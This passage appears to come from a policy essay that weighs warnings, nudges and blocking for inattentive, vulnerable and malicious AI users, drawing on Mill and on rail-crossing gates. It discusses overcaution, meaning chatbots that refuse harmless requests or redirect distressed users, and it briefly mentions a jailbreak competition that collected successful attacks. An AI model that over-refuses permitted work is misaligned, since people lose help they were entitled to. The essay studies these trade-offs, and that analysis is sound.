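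By this standard, a company should not withhold information from a competent adult who wants to risk his own health. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) similarly argues that personal autonomy and consumer choice may sometimes outweigh safety in product law. The objection has less force at a crossing, because a driver who fails to stop also endangers the people on the train, as happened at Kerang. Mill allows interference with conduct that threatens others, so the success of gates can't justify blocking AI users who endanger only themselves.

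One response is to slow people down without overruling them. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) suggests that a system could warn about a risk, propose a safer option, or pause and ask a question if the user seems confused or under pressure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares such a system to a professional adviser who must act in the client's interests but leaves the decision to them. These measures respect a competent adult's choice, but they work only if the system can distinguish a user who is confused from one who is determined.

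Users' freedom to switch makes blocking less effective, but defenders of filters might also rely on it when they argue that a private company is free to decide what it sells and users can go elsewhere. As companies close off more of the alternatives, a refusal becomes more like a ban, and it matters more who chose the rules. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises but does not settle the question of whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define a person's long-term good.

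### The inattentive user

An inattentive user who wants a correct answer but misses the error is the closest match to a driver at a crossing. For this user, the evidence favours a specific warning that interrupts them when the system detects a problem. A disclaimer on every page has weaker and less consistent support. Adding sources is useful because they help the user act on the warning.

Blocking every doubtful answer would usually be a mistake. If 70% of the answers a detector flags are right, blocking them would remove seven good answers for every three bad ones, while a warning lets the user check all ten. A barrier makes more sense if the next step is irreversible. For example, a coding assistant about to delete a company's database should have to wait for confirmation or work on a copy.

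The evidence for this choice comes mostly from browsers, where the detector was often right and users lost little by leaving a suspicious site. An AI warning that is usually wrong could soon lose its effect, so a company should test it for months in daily use, against a randomly chosen group of users who don't see it.

### The vulnerable user

Some users can't protect themselves by heeding a warning, for example because they are children or in a crisis. Mill's exceptions apply to many of them. The best-supported approach is to withhold the dangerous details, keep responding kindly and bring in a person who can help. The evidence for this approach is much weaker than the evidence for crossing gates, because nobody has published a comparison of what happens to users afterwards.

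Ending the conversation could itself do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some users felt rejected by scripted refusals and hotline messages and, in one description, had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper warns that a sudden refusal could leave a distressed person isolated. Such accounts can't show how often this happens, or how many people a refusal protected. Even a gentle change of subject may not solve the problem, since *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) counts replies that redirect the conversation as refusals.

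Vulnerability can also come and go. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) treats it as arising from a person's situation, not as a fixed trait, and calls for responses between full compliance and refusal. Labeling an account "vulnerable adult" would therefore miss some people when they are most vulnerable and restrict others who are fine. *GrandGuard* (2026) raises a related concern that older people may lose independence if a chatbot refuses too many harmless requests. It recommends adjusting the thresholds, explaining interventions and encouraging users to contact someone they trust.

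Protecting children justifies stronger default limits. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends restrictions that don't rely only on what users say about themselves, and reliable escalation for signs of self-harm, abuse or grooming. A collection of incidents can show which dangers occur, but not how many of them these restrictions would prevent. Checking ages also reduces privacy.

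### The malicious user

A malicious user learns nothing new from a warning, though it might still deter someone who is merely curious or fears getting caught, as may have happened on Pornhub. For determined users, the evidence supports filters, monitoring across many requests and, where it works, removing the capability.

The test results are clearer here than for the other two groups, but they measure blocked attempts, not prevented harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that each current technique has flaws and that combining several layers can protect much better. The table of thresholds suggests that the case for blocking is strongest for weapons that could kill many people, even if some attackers succeed elsewhere.

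Legal pressure on developers may be a less suitable tool. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that lawsuits should be a primary way to govern the development of advanced models, especially when customers misuse a model to harm others.

Mill's treatment of poisons suggests a measure between a warning and a ban. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He proposed instead that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Keeping records of AI use for a limited time similarly lets honest users continue while making misuse harder to hide. Such records can't help with a model that someone runs at home, and they leave the company with private conversations to protect.

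A company rarely knows which kind of user it is dealing with. A question about how much of a medicine is dangerous could come from a careless parent, a suicidal teenager or a poisoner. The company doesn't have to identify the sender if the chatbot withholds the dangerous amount, explains what to do after an overdose, and gives the number of a poison helpline. This helps the parent, gives the teenager a way to reach a person, and tells the poisoner very little. A nurse who needs the exact figure would have to look it up elsewhere.
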